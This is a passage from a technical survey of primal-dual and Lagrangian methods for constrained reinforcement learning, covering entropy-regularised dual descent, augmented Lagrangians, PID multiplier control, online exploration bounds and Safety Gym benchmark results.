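3. Set λ_{t+1} = (1 − ημ)λ_t + η(J_C(π_t) − d), and keep it between zero and a cap.
4. After T rounds, fix the multiplier and train a policy against it. Deploy that policy.

The parameter μ ≥ 0 adds a term (μ/2)λ² to the dual function. Step 4 uses the average of all the multipliers if μ = 0 and the last one if μ > 0. Averaging multipliers requires only one running sum per constraint, with no need to store old policies or draw one at random. It is sound because D is convex, so D's value at the average multiplier is at most the average of its values at the individual multipliers. Without entropy, many policies could be optimal for the final multiplier, so step 4 would be an instance of the scalarisation fallacy.

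The recovered policy can still be very sensitive to the multiplier. In the bridge problem with limit 0.3 and τ = 0.01, the correct multiplier is about 1.008. If the multiplier is 0.01 too low, the recovered policy takes the unsafe bridge 54% of the time. A smaller τ reduces the loss of reward but increases this sensitivity.

When the inner loop solves for the policy accurately, Lu and colleagues prove a rate of about 1/ε⁴ with μ = 0. Setting μ and τ both proportional to ε improves this to 1/ε². The slope of D then changes at a rate between μ and about 1/τ, and gradient descent on such a function takes about 1/(τμ) rounds. However, a positive μ introduces the same kind of bias as in RPG-PD, a leftover violation of μλ.

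With K = 1, the inner loop disappears and the algorithm becomes a primal-dual method. It works because the target moves slowly. A small change in λ changes the best policy only slightly, so the previous policy is a good starting point for the next round. Let e be the largest error in the policy's log-probabilities. Near the target, one natural-gradient step reduces it to at most

(γ/(1 − γ)) · e²

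With γ = 0.9 the factor is 9, so an error of 0.01 falls to 0.0009, but an error above 1/9 may not shrink. The strongest theorem therefore assumes a warm start, in which the algorithm first solves the problem accurately for λ = 0 and gets a policy that ignores the constraint. The guarantee covers only the policy recovered at the end, and the policies used before then may be very unsafe.

Each extra inner step squares the error again, which explains the final rate. Ignoring constants, the target moves by η/τ per round, so the remaining error is about (η/τ) to the power 2^K. This error biases the measured constraint gap. The bias shifts the multiplier by a factor 1/μ and the policy by a further factor 1/τ. With μ = τ = ε, keeping the policy's error below ε requires

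(η/ε)^(2^K) ≤ ε³, or η = ε^(1 + 3/2^K)

The algorithm needs about 1/(ημ) rounds, which gives 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K). At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers are as follows.

| Inner steps K | Exponent | Rounds | Policy steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3,162 | 3,162 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 562 | 1,125 |
| 3 | 2.375 | 237 | 711 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 154 | 616 |
| 5 | 2.09 | 124 | 620 |
| Very large | 2 | 100 | 100 × K |

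Most of the gain comes from the second and third inner steps. Beyond about four, extra steps add more work than they save at this accuracy. Without the warm start, the rate for K = 1 is 1/ε⁵, or 100,000 rounds.

None of these theorems needs the coverage assumption. The proof bounds how much the action values change in every state when λ changes, however rarely a policy visits that state, and then uses entropy to bound the change in the policy. But the update needs accurate action values in every state, so an engineer who estimates them from sampled episodes still has to reach those states.

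The experiments leave two parts of the theory untested. In the bridge problem, where the unregularised method oscillates, the new method converged with K = 1. Lu and colleagues set the policy's step size to (1 − γ)/τ, and with a single state, one step of that size gives exactly the best policy. The test therefore shows that full dual descent works, but does not test an approximate inner solution. They also tested two small grid problems with 21 and 25 states, where one step is only approximate. The method converged fastest of the six compared and did not oscillate. But episodes started in every state with equal probability, so these tests satisfied the coverage assumption that the theorem does not require.

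### The augmented Lagrangian method

Entropy gives each multiplier a unique policy at the price of some bias. A penalty on the squared violation can do the same without bias, as Platt and Barr found for neural networks in 1987. The same group applies this idea to CMDPs in an earlier paper. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, train the policy on

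J_R(π) − (1/(2κ)) · [max(0, λ + κ(J_C(π) − d))² − λ²]

where κ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Unless the policy is far inside the limit, this equals the ordinary Lagrangian minus (κ/2)(J_C(π) − d)². If the policy's cost is below d − λ/κ, the expression no longer depends on the cost, so a safe policy gains nothing by becoming safer still.

In effect, the policy faces the price

max(0, λ + κ(J_C(π) − d))

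An ordinary multiplier rises only after violations accumulate, and it stays high for a while after they stop. The extra term raises the weight on the constraint immediately and lowers it as the cost approaches the limit, before λ has changed, so κ acts as friction in the spring analogy. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same explanation for why the penalty reduces oscillation.

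In the original bridge problem, with limit 1/2, the best policy for a given λ is p = 1/2 + (1 − λ)/κ, cut off at 0 and 1. After each solution, Lu and colleagues move λ halfway to the effective multiplier at the new policy, λ + κ(p − 1/2). With κ = 1 and λ starting at 0, the values of λ are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and the corresponding values of p are 1, 1, 1, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, approaching 1/2. Neither overshoots, and together they converge to the exact saddle point.

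The same damping explains some optimistic methods. In *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) study a multiplier update that adds ω times the latest change in the violation. Over all rounds, these additions sum to ω times the current violation, which is the amount the augmented Lagrangian adds to the multiplier. For equality constraints, they prove that the two methods produce identical policies when each multiplier update is paired with one gradient step. For inequality constraints, both methods can converge to the same solutions.

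This seems to contradict ReLOAD's result that making only one player optimistic can fail. The order of updates explains the apparent contradiction, at least in the bridge problem. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien update the multiplier first and then the policy. With all step sizes and ω at 0.1, that order brings the pair about 27% closer to the saddle point per turn, whereas simultaneous updates move it slowly away. When training takes several policy steps per multiplier update, the equivalence no longer holds, and they recommend the explicit penalty.

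Too large a penalty also causes problems. *CSPO* (2026) warns that in deep reinforcement learning, using one coefficient for both the penalty and the multiplier's step can make the multiplier grow rapidly and oscillate. Sampling noise could be one cause, since with κ = 10, an error of 0.05 in the estimated cost changes the weight on cost in the policy's objective by 0.5.

### Solving the penalised problem

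The effective multiplier in the augmented Lagrangian depends on the policy's own cost, so the policy's training reward changes with every policy step. Standard proofs for policy gradient assume a fixed reward. Lu and colleagues instead use the penalised objective's concavity in the occupancy measure. Their solver adds a multiple of the current action values to the action probabilities and projects the result onto valid distributions. Its error after k steps is proportional to 1/k. The constant of proportionality contains 1/ρ_min², where ρ_min is the probability of the least likely starting state, so it includes a factor of 10¹² when there are a million equally likely starting states.

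The method needs about 1/ε² multiplier updates. The t-th update requires the policy to be within about 1/t² of optimal, which takes about t² steps. The total is about 1/ε⁶ steps, or a million at ε = 0.1.

For larger problems, Lu and colleagues replace this solver with PPO or SPMA, another policy-gradient method. They tested both on three simulated robots from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, where the cost comes from moving too fast and the cost limit is 25. They compared them with PPO using an ordinary multiplier (PPO-Lag) and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each policy update directly. Each cell below gives the final policy's average return, its average cost minus the limit, and that difference in the worst run.

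| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPMA, augmented | 3,202; −2.7; +7.2 | 2,933; −0.7; +1.9 | 1,687; −6.1; −2.7 |
| PPO, augmented | 3,043; +2.4; +12.7 | 2,934; −7.1; −3.8 | 1,644; −9.9; −2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 3,224; −5.0; −2.3 | 3,010; −7.7; −3.2 | 1,675; −6.6; +7.7 |
| CPO | 3,011; −11.3; −4.0 | 2,686; +6.2; +68.6 | 1,683; +3.9; +50.1 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the SPMA version satisfies the constraint most consistently, but their figures do not show that it is more consistent than PPO-Lag. PPO-Lag met the limit in every run on two of the three robots and earned slightly more reward than the SPMA version on both. The SPMA version met the limit in every run only on the hopper. It did stay closer to the limit on average, and Lu and colleagues report that it oscillated least during training.

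The tuning also limits what the comparison can show. The comparison used one fixed group of settings for CPO. For each of the other three methods, it used whichever of several groups gave the highest return among those that roughly met the limit at the end. A method that oscillates can pass such a test if a run with one of those groups happens to end when the method roughly meets the limit.

### Comparing the rates

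Lu and colleagues compare last-iterate guarantees by the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to reach an error of ε. The table below follows theirs for tabular policies, which have a separate probability for every state-action pair, but uses the squared logarithm from the original theorems where they print ln(1/ε). "Inner loop" means that the method must solve for the policy accurately before each multiplier update.

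| Method | Constraints | Rate | Coverage assumed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, accelerated | Several | 1/ε² | Yes | Inner loop |
| Ying and colleagues, halving | One | log²(1/ε) | Yes | Inner loop |
| Gladin and colleagues | Several | log²(1/ε) | Yes | Inner loop; rate applies only at very small ε |
| Ding and colleagues, RPG-PD | One | 1/ε⁶ | Yes | Floor on action probabilities |
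| Ding and colleagues, OPG-PD | One | log²(1/ε) | Yes | Constants may be unbounded |
| Montenegro and colleagues, C-PG | Several | 1/ε² | Yes | Constants may be unbounded |
| Moskovitz and colleagues, ReLOAD | Several | None given | No | |
| Müller and colleagues | Several | 1/ε¹⁰ | No | Episodes of fixed length |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | Several | 1/ε⁶ | Yes | Inner loop |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | Several | 1/ε² | No | Inner loop |
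| Lu and colleagues, K = 1 | Several | 1/ε⁵ | No | |
| Lu and colleagues, K = 1, warm start | Several | 1/ε^3.5 | No | Accurate first policy |

The fastest rates come with conditions that can cancel their advantage. Gladin and colleagues estimate that, ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound beats those of the 1/ε methods only when ε is below about ζ/(1 − γ)². With ζ = 10⁻⁷ and γ = 0.9, this threshold is 10⁻⁵, which is far more accuracy than most applications need.

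### Beyond tables

Both papers by Lu and colleagues also cover log-linear policies, which compute each action's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features. For dual descent, the 1/ε^3.5 rate still holds if the features can represent the action values in every state to within about ε⁴, which is 0.0001 at ε = 0.1. The algorithm fits the values on a fixed set of state-action pairs, at most 1,830 for 60 features, so it must be able to evaluate the policy starting from each pair.

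Lu and colleagues' ε⁴ condition bounds the worst-case error, while the ε⁶ condition for Mondal and Aggarwal's PDR-ANPG bounds a mean squared error. At ε = 0.1, PDR-ANPG therefore allows a typical error of 0.001, ten times the worst-case error that Lu and colleagues allow, although they present their condition as the milder one. But log-linear policies do not satisfy PDR-ANPG's condition on the Fisher matrix.

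No theorem in either paper covers deep networks, whose features change during training. This matters most when recovering the final policy, because a network may stop short of the best policy for the settled multiplier. In the bridge problem with limit 0.3 and τ = 0.01, a policy can come within 0.001 of the best regularised objective and still take the unsafe bridge 51% of the time. The training objective would look nearly optimal, so engineers would have to measure the cost separately. One-shot dualisation for language models, described in a later section, also finds the multiplier first and then trains a single policy against it.

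## Guarantees when the policy must be learned from samples

Most of the theorems so far assume that an algorithm can compute each policy's expected reward and cost exactly. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to estimate both from the episodes it runs, which gives noisy estimates and requires trying actions whose costs it does not yet know.

### Noise keeps the last policy moving

Let x_t measure how far training is from its solution. Suppose each round of regularised training removes a fraction ητ of x_t, where η is the step size and τ the strength of the regularisation, and adds a random estimation error n_t:

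x_{t+1} = (1 − ητ)x_t + ηn_t

If the errors average to zero and have standard deviation σ, the variance of x settles at about ησ²/(2τ), and longer training does not reduce it. In the bridge problem, the optimal policy takes the unsafe bridge half the time, so a single crossing has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability and σ = 1/2. With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, x has a standard deviation of about 0.11. Averaging 100 crossings per round reduces this to 0.011. A step size 100 times smaller has the same effect but needs 100 times as many rounds, so both remedies take about 100 times as much data. Without regularisation, τ is zero and the errors accumulate without limit.

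Errors can also be systematic, for example when the agent has seldom visited some state. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, include such errors in the inequality for Φ_t, the distance from the current policy and multiplier to the regularised saddle point. Without its constants, and for a policy class that can represent every update, it reads

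Φ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ)Φ_t + η²B + ηβ_t

where β_t bounds the error in the estimated values. If β_t stayed at a fixed β, the inequality would only keep the distance below about ηB/τ + β/τ. A smaller step size reduces the first part but not the second, which requires better estimates.

### Exploration can break the limit

To encourage trying actions with little data, these algorithms add a bonus to each action's estimated reward and subtract a bonus from its estimated cost. The bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n tries. This approach, known as optimism in the face of uncertainty, is unrelated to the optimistic updates of ReLOAD and OPG-PD, which predict the next gradient.

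Suppose the agent in the bridge problem knows everything except the cost of the unsafe bridge, and subtracts 1/√n from its estimate of that cost after n crossings. After four crossings, the bridge appears to cost 1/2, so always taking it seems to satisfy the limit of 1/2. After 100 crossings, it appears to cost 0.9, and the agent may take it with probability 0.56. After 10,000 crossings, that probability falls to 0.505, so the agent still exceeds the limit, as it has throughout, but by a shrinking amount.

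Müller and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid violations entirely, because the agent can learn that an action is unsafe only by trying it. An agent that already has a safe policy can start from it, but their algorithm does not assume one, so it can guarantee at most that violations become small or rare.

### How a last-iterate argument bounds total violation

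Müller and colleagues proved the first sublinear bound on strong regret for a primal-dual method that does not need a safe policy in advance. Strong regret adds up only the reward shortfalls, just as strong violation adds up only the excess costs. A sublinear bound means the total grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, so the average per episode goes to zero.

Before each episode, the algorithm estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all past data and adds the bonuses. It evaluates the current policy in this estimated model, takes one regularised step on the policy and the multipliers, and then runs the episode. The entropy term also gets a bonus, because the policy's future entropy depends on which states it reaches.

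The proof bounds Φ_t for every episode and then converts distance into reward and cost. With h steps per episode, each policy's reward shortfall and its violation are at most

h^(3/2) · √(2Φ_t) + bias from the regularisation

Because this holds for each policy separately, Müller and colleagues can add up the positive parts.

The exponent in the final bound comes from balancing several errors. Müller and colleagues set τ proportional to T^(−1/7), η to T^(−5/7) and the cap on the multipliers to T^(1/14). The estimation errors total about √T over the run and add about η · cap · √T = T^(−1/7) to Φ_t. The square root of this contribution, T^(−1/14), has the same order as the regularisation bias. Multiplying by T episodes gives T^(13/14), or about T^0.93, for both strong regret and strong violation.

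Müller and colleagues did not use these theoretical values in their simulations. They call them overly pessimistic, since a run needs many episodes before the regularised method shows any benefit. For each algorithm, they tried six configurations and reported the best. The experiments therefore support regularisation as a way to damp oscillation but do not test the tuning that the theorem requires.

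### Settings that shrink during training

Müller and colleagues choose η and τ from a planned number of episodes and keep them fixed. In *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) instead shrink both, with η_t = (t + 3)^(−11/14) and τ_t = (t + 3)^(−1/7). They also change the bonus, because the usual one contains the logarithm of the planned run length, which grows without limit for a run with no planned end. Their bonus depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of visits, so it shrinks fast enough.

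The result is a uniform PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee. With high probability, for every ε at once, the number of episodes whose policy misses the optimal reward or the cost limit by more than ε is at most proportional to ε^(−7), up to logarithmic factors. The policies must therefore converge, because only finitely many of them can have an error above any given size. The total error over T episodes is also at most proportional to T^(6/7), because the k-th largest error is at most proportional to k^(−1/7).

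Müller and colleagues say their proof shows that their algorithm converges in the last iterate, while Kitamura and colleagues list it as lacking last-iterate convergence. Which description is right depends on the definition. A longer planned run guarantees a better final policy, but with η and τ fixed, training past the planned end does not bring the policy ever closer to the optimum.

Kitamura and colleagues tested their method on a random problem with 30 states, three actions and ten steps per episode, and it converged quickly. It oscillated without regularisation, settled on a biased solution with fixed η and τ, and learned slowly with the usual bonus. They show a single run and report that other random seeds gave similar results.

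### What the rates mean for real runs

The table below sets every constant to 1 and ignores logarithms. The two middle columns give the average violation per episode that each bound allows.

| Bound on strong violation | 10,000 episodes | 1 million episodes | Extra episodes needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, T^(13/14) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 16,384 times as many |
| Kitamura and colleagues, T^(6/7) | 0.27 | 0.14 | 128 times as many |
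| A √T bound | 0.01 | 0.001 | 4 times as many |

The true constants make the bounds much weaker. Kitamura and colleagues' bound on total regret contains a factor of h⁴, but total regret can never exceed hT. Even with every other factor set to 1, the bound is below hT only when T is above h²¹, which is 10²¹ episodes for the ten-step problem in their experiment.

Müller and colleagues note that training against a slightly stricter limit makes most episodes strictly safe. With their rate, both the necessary margin and the upper bound on the fraction of unsafe episodes are of order T^(−1/28), which is 0.61 after a million episodes. The theorems establish that violations eventually fade, but an engineer can't use them to predict how many will occur in a run of realistic length.

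Both methods use the Slater margin ξ to set the cap on the multipliers, so the designer must know in advance at least a lower bound on the slack that some policy can achieve. Neither method requires a safe policy to start from.

### FlexDOME: a safety margin that shrinks

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) reduces the total violation by training against a stricter limit at first and relaxing it as the agent collects data. In episode t, the paper's algorithm, FlexDOME, uses the constraint J_C(π) ≤ d − δ_t, where the margin δ_t shrinks over time, together with RPG-PD's two regularisation terms at strength τ_t.

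After an initial period, the errors in episode t satisfy

reward shortfall ≤ h^(3/2) · √(2Φ_t) + h log|A| · τ_t + (h/ξ) · δ_t

violation ≤ max(0, h^(3/2) · √(2Φ_t) + (4h/ξ) · τ_t − δ_t)

A wider margin reduces the violation and costs reward.

Earlier methods used margins to control weak violation, for which it is enough that the margins add up to at least the total error. To control strong violation, the margin must cover the error in each episode. For example, if the error alternates between 0.2 and 0 and the margin is always 0.1, the totals match, but every second episode still exceeds the limit by 0.1.

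The margin must also shrink no faster than the error. Suppose the error is t^(−1/6) and the margin is 10t^(−1/2). The margin is larger for the first 1,000 episodes, but after that the error is larger, and the strong violation grows as T^(5/6). If the error is instead 10t^(−1/2) and the margin is 2t^(−1/6), violations occur only in the first 125 episodes, and the strong violation stays constant after that.

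FlexDOME sets η_t = t^(−5/6) and τ_t = t^(−1/6). The effect of the starting point then fades as t^(−1/2) and the error from the updates as t^(−1/3). The estimation error and the regularisation bias fade more slowly, as t^(−1/6) up to logarithmic factors. The margin therefore has to shrink as t^(−1/6) too, with a large enough constant and a slowly growing logarithmic factor to keep it larger than these errors.

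The exponent 1/6 follows from the recursion. Estimation errors of size t^(−1/2) leave a distance of about t^(−1/2)/τ_t, and the error in reward or cost scales as the square root of this distance. If τ_t = t^(−a), that error is t^(−1/4 + a/2), while the bias is t^(−a). The two are equal at a = 1/6. A smaller τ_t would reduce the bias but increase the error due to estimation.

Zuo and colleagues conclude that strong violation stays constant up to logarithmic factors, while strong regret grows as T^(5/6). The margin accounts for part of this regret, since its sum over T episodes also grows as T^(5/6).

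One step of the argument needs more support. The regularised saddle point moves as τ_t and δ_t shrink, but the bound on Φ_t includes only the starting distance, the updates and the estimation errors, so the stated rates depend on this movement being negligible. Kitamura and colleagues, whose target also moves, require the exponents of η_t and τ_t to add up to less than 1, which makes the effect of old errors fade sooner, whereas FlexDOME's exponents add up to exactly 1.

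Zuo and colleagues also prove a last-iterate theorem. If η is proportional to ε³ and both τ and the margin are proportional to ε, then after about 1/ε⁴ rounds the policy's reward is within order ε of the optimum and the policy does not violate the limit. The proof assumes a known model, so it does not cover errors from exploration.

### FlexDOME in experiments

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. Each run lasted 80,000 episodes, and they averaged the results over five random seeds. They multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too conservative.

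The formula for the margin shows how conservative it is. An episode's total cost in these problems is at most 5. Even with the largest possible slack, 2.5, the prescribed margin is about 26,000 in the first episode and still about 4,900 in the last. The theorem's guarantees begin only once the margin is below half the slack, which would take about 2 × 10^27 episodes. The proof allows the maximum violation in every episode before then and includes the total in the "constant". The experiments used a scaled-down margin, which fell from about 0.26 to 0.05.

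In one group of tests, the limit varied at random and the agent had to estimate its mean. FlexDOME was the only method that kept the violation near zero in each episode. Kitamura and colleagues' method and the unregularised primal-dual method oscillated, and their strong violation kept growing. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME again had the least violation but somewhat more regret than Kitamura and colleagues' method.

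That trade-off is built into the test because, when the constraint is expressed in terms of costs, every action's cost equals its reward, as in the bridge problem. With a fixed limit, a policy that stays 0.05 below it earns 0.05 less than the optimum, and one that exceeds it earns more by the amount of the excess. The same margin could reduce reward by less in a problem where safety and reward conflict less.

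Removing the regularisation brought back severe oscillations, so a margin alone did not prevent them. Wider margins reduced violation but increased regret. The experiments support combining a small shrinking margin with regularisation, but the margin's size came from tuning.

### Low total violation without a settled policy

Some algorithms have much better bounds on total violation but no guarantee for the last policy. Zuo and colleagues list three, OPTAUG-CMDP, CPD-PO and OMDPD, whose strong regret and strong violation both grow only as √T. The convergence guarantees for all three apply to averages over the iterates. OPTAUG-CMDP needs a known safe policy.

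A run can have a small total violation and still end with an unsafe policy. Suppose a run violates the limit by 1 in every episode whose number is a perfect square, and is otherwise optimal. After a million episodes its strong violation is 1,000, which is √T, but the last policy violates the limit because a million is a perfect square. Conversely, a run whose violation in episode t is t^(−1/14) converges to a safe policy, but its strong violation after a million episodes is about 400,000.

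A bound on strong violation makes it safer to deploy a randomly chosen checkpoint. In the perfect-square run, a random draw has a 0.1% chance of picking an unsafe policy. Tran and colleagues note that a strong regret guarantee applies to the mixture of all the policies but does not directly cover the final one.

Mixtures also need far less data in theory. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2025) run many primal-dual rounds inside the estimated model before each episode and mix the resulting policies. The returned policy is within ε of the optimal reward and exceeds the cost limit by at most ε after a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε², which matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. Tightening the limit by a fixed amount removes the remaining violation, and the number of episodes is still proportional to 1/ε². However, Liu and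 colleagues allow cancellation when measuring regret and violation during training. Kitamura and colleagues leave open whether the gap between their regret rate and √T comes from their proof or from a real limit on primal-dual methods with guarantees like theirs.

### Large state spaces

All the last-iterate results above for unknown environments use tables with an entry for every state and action. Tran and colleagues extend them to problems with structure, such as linear CMDPs, where rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in a fixed list of known features. In a linear CMDP, the number of episodes needed depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. A second version of their result allows more general classes of value functions.

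The algorithm estimates values from episodes by regression, without modelling the transitions. It adds bonuses and fits a log-linear policy to the ideal update. The fit only has to match differences between actions in the same state, since adding the same amount to every action's score in a state leaves the policy unchanged. The algorithm learns from ordinary episodes, whereas PDR-ANPG, from the earlier section on regularised updates, needs a simulator that can restart from chosen states.

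The final error is of order ε + ε_act^(1/3), ignoring other constants, where ε_act measures the error in fitting the policy. A final error of 0.1 therefore requires ε_act to be about 0.001. The cube root matches PDR-ANPG's sixth root because that method's ε_bias is a squared error.

For tables, ε_act is zero, and the final policy reaches accuracy ε after a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε⁶. Müller and colleagues' analysis implies 1/ε^14. At ε = 0.1, that is the difference between a million episodes and 100 trillion, without constants. The improvement comes mostly from a better bound on the multiplier. Müller and colleagues' proof has to allow for the regularised multiplier λ_τ being stuck at its cap, so it lets the cap grow as ε shrinks. Tran and colleagues rule this out by bounding the regularised Lagrangian at its saddle point from both sides. With one constraint, the Slater policy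 shows that it is at least ξλ_τ. Setting the multiplier to zero shows that it is at most h + τh log|A|. Together these give

λ_τ ≤ h(1 + τ log|A|)/ξ

A fixed cap above this value never takes effect. The violation at the saddle point is then at most τλ_τ, and τ can be proportional to ε instead of ε². This change alone improves the rate in Tran and colleagues' framework from 1/ε¹² to 1/ε⁶. They also tune only for the final policy, while Müller and colleagues choose settings that limit the total over all episodes.

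The 1/ε⁶ rate matches the one Tran and colleagues derive from FlexDOME's analysis, so the dependence on accuracy is not new in the tabular setting. The rate also requires reusing data from past episodes. It becomes 1/ε¹⁰ if the algorithm discards that data and collects a fresh batch for each update.

Tran and colleagues tested the linear version on a synthetic problem with ten states, six actions, six features and four steps per episode. The cost limit was 1.86 out of a possible 4. They compared τ = 0.02 with τ = 0 over 15,000 updates and measured how much the policy's cost varied during the last 2,000. Their measure was the width of the range left after discarding the highest and lowest 10% of values in each run. The table gives the median over 30 runs.

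| Data | Regularised | Unregularised |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh batch of 32,000 episodes per update | 0.0027 | 0.2234 |
| One new episode per update, all data kept | 0.0068 | 0.1790 |

The unregularised method still oscillated with large batches, so sampling noise was not the main cause. The runs that kept all their data used only 15,000 episodes, whereas the theorem's leading factors come to about 10^18 for a problem of this size at an accuracy of 0.1. The regularised method therefore settled far sooner than the theory guarantees.

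The widths in the table measure how steady each method is, not whether it satisfies the constraint. A regularised policy can settle slightly above the limit, and neither method used a safety margin in training. Both also updated the policy and multiplier simultaneously, so an unregularised baseline with alternating updates might have oscillated less.

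## Experiments in simulated control: how multipliers behave in practice

The constants in the theorems above are too large or too uncertain to predict how a training run of realistic length will behave. Researchers have therefore tested multipliers on simulated robots, mostly in two collections of tasks, OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) and Safety-Gymnasium (2023). In Safety Gym, robots ranging from a simple point to a twelve-jointed dog must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Safety-Gymnasium has similar navigation tasks and adds velocity tasks, in which a hopper or an ant earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for breaking a speed limit.

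Most papers set the cost limit at 25 per episode. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and an unsafe step typically adds one unit of cost, so the limit allows about 2.5% of steps to be unsafe. PPO trained without a constraint far exceeds this limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that its average cost was 958 for the ant and 550 for the hopper.

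### The multiplier as a controller

A thermostat compares the measured temperature with a target and adjusts the heating. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes constrained training in the same way, with the policy's cost as the measurement, the limit d as the target, and the multiplier λ as the control. The ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. It responds late because the sum keeps growing until the violation ends. Stooke and colleagues observed the same quarter-cycle delay in a simulated robot dog as in the bridge problem.

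Their remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one. In each round it computes

Δ_t = J_C(π_t) − d

I_t = max(0, I_{t−1} + Δ_t)

∂_t = max(0, J_C(π_t) − J_C(π_{t−1}))

λ_t = max(0, K_P Δ_t + K_I I_t + K_D ∂_t)

The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the three terms. The proportional term responds to the current violation and vanishes when the violation does. The derivative term raises λ while cost is rising, even if the policy is still within the limit, and is zero when cost is falling. Setting K_P = K_D = 0 leaves only the ordinary multiplier. The integral term is necessary because without it λ could be positive only while the cost was above the limit or rising.

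The proportional term acts as friction in Platt and Barr's spring analogy. In the bridge problem, suppose each round updates the multiplier and then the policy, with step size α. While the two circle the saddle point, the size of their swings is multiplied by √(1 − αK_P) each round. With α and K_I both at 0.1, raising K_P from 0.1 to 1 makes the swings shrink by about 98% per full circle, up from about 27%.

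### The link to optimistic updates

An optimistic multiplier update is a special case of this controller. Write g_t for the violation J_C(π_t) − d. Replacing g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1} in the ordinary update gives

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + ηg_t + η(g_t − g_{t−1})

Starting from λ = 0 and g_0 = 0, add up T rounds. The differences cancel except for the last violation, which leaves

λ_{T+1} = η Σ g_t + ηg_T

This is proportional-integral (PI) control with K_P = K_I = η. In the rule Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien studied, the latest change has its own coefficient ω, so K_P = ω and the damping can be much stronger. Unlike both, ReLOAD also makes the policy's update optimistic.

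The two rules stop being equivalent when λ reaches zero. With η = 0.1, suppose the violation has been −1 for long enough that both rules have λ = 0. If the violation then jumps to 1, the PI controller sets λ to 0.2 and the optimistic rule sets it to 0.3. If the violation is 0 in the next round, they set λ to 0.1 and 0.2, respectively. The optimistic rule's λ stays 0.1 higher until λ reaches zero again under either rule.

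### What proportional control changed in 2020

Stooke and colleagues added their controller to PPO and tested it on four Safety Gym tasks. In the hardest, they trained a robot dog to press buttons under cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Cost oscillated under integral control with K_I = 0.01, and adding proportional control with K_P = 1 damped the oscillation at all four limits. On another task with the dog, proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and rewards stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1.

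A larger integral gain, K_I, also removed the oscillations, but it reduced the reward. The bridge problem suggests why. If the policy starts at its optimum and the multiplier is off by v, the policy swings by up to v√(α/K_I). If the multiplier starts at its optimum and the policy is off by u, the multiplier swings by up to u√(K_I/α). Raising K_I a hundredfold therefore makes the policy's swing ten times smaller and the multiplier's ten times larger. In the robot experiments with K_I = 0.1, the multiplier jumped between extremes, so the policy had little chance to improve its reward steadily.

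Stooke and colleagues measured safety by summing the excess cost over all training iterations, which is the strong violation of earlier sections. Proportional control lowered this violation on all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1, and for the dog it reached combinations of high reward and low violation that integral control did not. Each point averages four runs. These were the best results on the benchmark in 2020, but the sum covers all of training and does not isolate the final policy's violation.

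### 2,480 runs on eight tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues ran the largest comparison since then in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026). They trained PPO on four navigation and four velocity tasks for 35 million steps per run. On each task they first tried 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and used the results to estimate the multiplier whose policy would just meet each of two cost limits. They then compared that fixed multiplier with the ordinary gradient update and a PID update at each limit. They used ten random seeds throughout, for a total of 2,480 runs.

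Each cell below gives the average return, then the average cost. The last column names the method with the highest return among those whose average cost met the limit.

| Task and limit | Fixed | Gradient | PID | Best within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4; 3.9 | 42.4; 9.6 | 41.3; 4.1 | Fixed |
| Circle, 25 | 45.2; 4.8 | 41.8; 19.9 | 46.1; 23.4 | PID |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8; 8.5 | 6.6; 9.1 | 22.3; 27.5 | Gradient |
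| Goal, 25 | 23.8; 25.5 | 22.8; 25.5 | 24.7; 30.8 | None |
| Button, 10 | 0.3; 11.4 | 0.5; 7.8 | 3.8; 15.6 | Gradient |
| Button, 25 | 3.8; 14.1 | 5.6; 26.7 | 5.4; 24.9 | PID |
| Push, 10 | 0.9; 11.9 | 0.6; 8.9 | 2.0; 10.7 | Gradient |
| Push, 25 | 5.0; 28.1 | 4.4; 25.4 | 5.5; 20.4 | PID |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292; 6.3 | 1,683; 24.5 | 1,444; 26.6 | Gradient |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980; 428.9 | 1,683; 357.8 | 1,713; 347.5 | PID |
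| Walker, 25 | 2,669; 3.0 | 3,128; 22.6 | 3,132; 29.8 | Gradient |
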